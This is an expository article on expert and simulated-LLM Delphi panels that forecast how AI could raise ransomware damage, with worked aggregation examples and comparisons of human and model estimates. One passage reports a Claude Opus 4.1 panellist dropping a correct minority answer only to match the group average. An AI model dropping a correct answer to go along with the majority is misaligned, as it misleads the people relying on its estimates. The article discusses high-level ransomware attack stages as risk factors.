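The researchers divided the chance of success into steps, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator privileges and reaching other machines. The experts estimated ten factors in all. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

The experts imagined AI systems at five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task the AI could solve from one of two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) or BountyBench (real software flaws). Each expert estimated ten factors at every level, gave a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates, and went through them all twice. The researchers had invited 43 people, of whom nine took part.

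Breaking the forecast into factors showed where the experts disagreed. They broadly agreed that an AI limited to the easier tasks would hardly help a gang get into a network, but they were divided on how many new attackers AI would attract. Some thought the main barrier was winning the trust of the groups that supply ransomware, rather than technical skill. One of these groups, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to bypass these groups with old ransomware code that anyone can download.

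One of the widest disagreements was over whether AI would help persuade victims to pay. An AI that is excellent at hacking may not be a good negotiator. One argument was that older systems learned all their abilities from the same broad training, so a good coder was usually a good writer too, but newer systems get extra technical training that may not improve their writing. A single estimate of total damage would have hidden this disagreement about how AI develops. Researchers could test whether AI helps by having people negotiate simulated ransoms with and without it.

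Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. The researchers treat a low correlation as a possible sign of over- or underconfidence, because they think people should be less sure when their peers disagree. But an expert who holds a different theory and already knows why the others disagree may have no reason to give a wider range.

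### When experts imagine different attacks

Dividing a forecast into factors can also produce a result that nobody believes. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues warn that experts may be thinking of different mechanisms when they estimate each factor. Suppose each attacker makes one attempt a year, and one expert thinks AI will bring in hundreds of clumsy amateurs while another thinks it will mainly help a few skilled gangs.

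| | Attackers | Chance of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who expects amateurs | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Expert who expects skilled gangs | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Average of each factor | 220 | 27.5% | 60.5 |

Both experts expect 20 successful attacks, but averaging their answers factor by factor gives about 60. The ransomware study avoided this by repeatedly picking one expert at random and taking every factor from that person. In this example, the result would stay at 20. The method keeps each expert's account of the attack intact, though it still gives every expert equal weight.

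This doesn't help an expert who thinks the model has the wrong factors. The ransomware model assumes that every step must succeed, that a step can't partly succeed, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response to AI. The researchers also chose their scenarios mostly from familiar kinds of attack. Someone who expects AI to help defenders more than attackers has no place to record that view. They could lower their estimates for several steps to allow for better defences, but that would make the estimates hard to interpret. Or they could accept the assumption for the exercise and appear to agree with everyone else.

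Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left out new defences and new kinds of attack. They expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they thought new kinds of attack would be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Experts could dispute both forecasts, but the panel wasn't asked about them.

The number of steps in an argument also affects confidence in its conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an AI system was safe to release, which had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, someone would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component. A cautious person who never goes above 95% would end up at 70%. As with Teshi's two calculations about human survival, the choice of what has to go right influences the answer.

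SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would accept whatever figures the researchers supplied. They secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is reassuring about the figures, but the test involved only one reviewer and didn't cover the model's structure. Organisers could check the structure by also asking each expert for a direct estimate of the total damage. If an expert's direct estimate is ten times the total implied by their estimates of the model's factors, the model has probably left out something they consider important.

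### Language models as panellists

The nine experts covered only one of SaferAI's nine attack scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They tried a second round but used only one because the second didn't noticeably improve the estimates. The simulated panel therefore gave five separate answers and wasn't a Delphi study.

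On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. In some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

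*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) kept the second round. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study. The same language model played all five panel roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. It also mediated and wrote the summary between rounds. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, repeating the whole ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost about $11, whereas the human experts had needed weeks.

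#### How accurate the estimates were

Nobody knows the true answers to the ransomware questions, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. For each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean. The estimates became much worse when the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the panellists were using what they knew about the systems, not just the pattern of the numbers.

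When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the scores of the one benchmark published before their training ended, without giving them any other information, the errors were about three to four times as large, which suggests that the models had not memorised those scores.

These results are good, but the test used only one round, so it did not measure whether feedback improves accuracy. Estimating a missing score from similar scores is also much easier than estimating how criminals will behave. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so the panellists were overconfident if we read those ranges as near-certain limits.

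#### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with simulated panels. In the first, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone with AI's help could develop malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8 points. A simulated panel can therefore match one human panel more closely than a second human panel does, though this partly reflects how much the human panels disagreed.

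In the ransomware study, both simulated panels were close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. For one count, which was 10 without AI, the humans' median with the most capable AI was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175.

The third study covered sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050, with high warming, the two simulated panels estimated about 65 millimetres and the human experts estimated 120. For 2300, the two simulated panels' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. In all three studies, the simulated panels were closest to the human experts on questions near known figures, and disagreed most where the experts had the least evidence.

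Cheap panels are easy to consult again when new evidence arrives. After Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 a few years of recent ice measurements, its median forecasts fell by 11% to 28%, including those for 2300. This shows that the panel responds to evidence, but not that a few years of measurements justify such a large change in a forecast for 2300, and the researchers don't claim they do.

### A correct answer that the panel talked itself out of

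The simulated experts' most revealing failure came from an ambiguous question about ransoms. The experts' worksheet listed the share of victims who paid (30%) and the average amount they paid ($550,000). The researchers wanted estimates of the average payment if attackers had AI's help. The human experts understood this, but four of the five panellists in each simulated panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

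In the Opus 4.1 panel, the panellist who had understood the question initially answered $575,000. The summary then reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. Although nobody had given the panellist a reason to think it was wrong, it lowered its answer to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The equivalent panellist in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had confused the size of a ransom with the chance of receiving one.

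When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000. Written reasons helped the researchers find the problem in the GPT-5.1 panel, but the Opus 4.1 panellists' reasons didn't mention the calculation. They found it only in the longer reasoning that the model had produced before answering, so an organiser who read only the submitted reasons would have missed it.

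This is one case, and no study here measured how often simulated panellists abandon a correct minority answer. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) that simulated experts would hardly be affected by the urge to follow the majority, because none had a stronger personality than the others. Opus 4.1's panellist conformed when it had only an average to follow.

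Bertolotti and Mari had one small model, GPT-4o mini, play both the organiser and the experts, who were given random nationalities and careers. They ran the study 12 times, with five rounds each. Geopolitical tensions and the need for collaboration came up in every run, and economic inequality came up in 11. These subjects may be important, or the model may just tend to bring them up. The organiser based new questions on the average answers and ignored their spread, so it couldn't identify the most divisive subjects. It also changed the questions each round, so the study couldn't measure whether the experts converged.

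### AI alongside human experts

Another option is to keep the human panel and add an AI. Speed and Metwally, who were working at Google, did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025). They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert statements on subjects such as concussion and back pain, using only evidence available at the time. They report full agreement on 95% of 40 items in their results section but 84% of 32 in their discussion, so it's unclear how well Gemini did.

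They then compared Gemini with six sleep specialists on 20 statements about insomnia. It agreed with most of the specialists on 19. The exception was a newer type of sleeping pill, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. Gemini cited research and general principles, but never practical obstacles or experience with patients. It may therefore be more useful for summarising the evidence than for representing a school of thought based on practice.

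In two further studies, on endurance and strength training, Speed and Metwally used a single round with six senior coaches and academics. They introduced a category called "conditional consensus" for items on which the ratings differed but the reasons showed that everyone agreed about when the advice applied. In the strength study, 94 of 159 items fell into this category. If one coach rates hard training highly because she is thinking of athletes, and another rates it poorly because he is thinking of beginners, they may not disagree. Ordinary percentage rules would miss this. But the facilitator alone decided which items belonged in the category, and could have mistaken a real dispute for a difference in circumstances.

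### Whether five roles amount to five theories

A malware analyst and a compliance officer may share the same theory of what AI will do, despite their different jobs. When one language model plays both, the two roles also draw on the same training and share any bias it produced, which averaging their estimates can't remove.

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the roles mattered in the ransomware study. Answers from the same model playing different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Answers from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 at the end. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the panel's average by three points or less.

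The second gap's persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were on separate panels and neither received the other's answers. Finding out whether their disagreement persists after feedback would require a mixed panel, which Lorenz and Fritz didn't test.

They also compared how far the simulated and human panels converged:

| Panel | Spread in first round | Spread in second round | Reasons that mention the panel's answers |
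|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.6% |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 46% |

The five GPT-5.1 panellists hardly disagreed at first. Opus 4.1's panellists did, but the spread of their estimates shrank by about 60% after one summary, while the human experts' spread shrank by about a quarter after a whole workshop. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models, not from the final spread.

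Organisers can also change how much simulated experts disagree by adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), several copies of a model had to agree on how to label pieces of text. At a higher temperature, copies of all six models tested were less likely to agree immediately. Giving the copies mismatched personalities had this effect in only half of the models. SaferAI chose a fairly high temperature to get more varied estimates, but random variation doesn't represent different theories.

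More detailed roles may work better. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) grouped real people's survey answers on three topics and turned each group's views into a role for a simulated participant. This raised the diversity of the simulated participants' starting opinions from about 7.5 to 27.7 on the study's scale, compared with about 18.8 for humans. Discussion brought the simulated participants closer on which considerations mattered, almost as much as it did for humans, but only the humans moved closer on which policies they preferred. The participants were debating policy rather than making forecasts, so the result may not carry over to a Delphi panel.

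The best hint of a difference in theory is the count for which Opus 4.1 gave 175 and GPT-5.1 gave 27. Both panels' answers mentioned the same obstacles, such as the police and a crowded criminal market. But GPT-5.1's answers described an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks as a skilled assistant for existing criminals, while Opus 4.1's said it would let many more people enter the field. The human experts had argued about much the same thing.

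None of these studies tested whether a simulated expert can hold a theory consistently. To test this, researchers could assign Anna's theory of technological progress to some panellists and Ben's to others, then tell everyone about another successful laboratory trial. If the panellists apply their theories consistently, only Anna's followers should raise their forecasts. The researchers could then show everyone the panel's median and see whether Ben's followers moved towards it without hearing a new argument. They could also vary how fully they describe each expert, as *More Is Not More* (2026) does with five levels, from no role to a 150-word life story.
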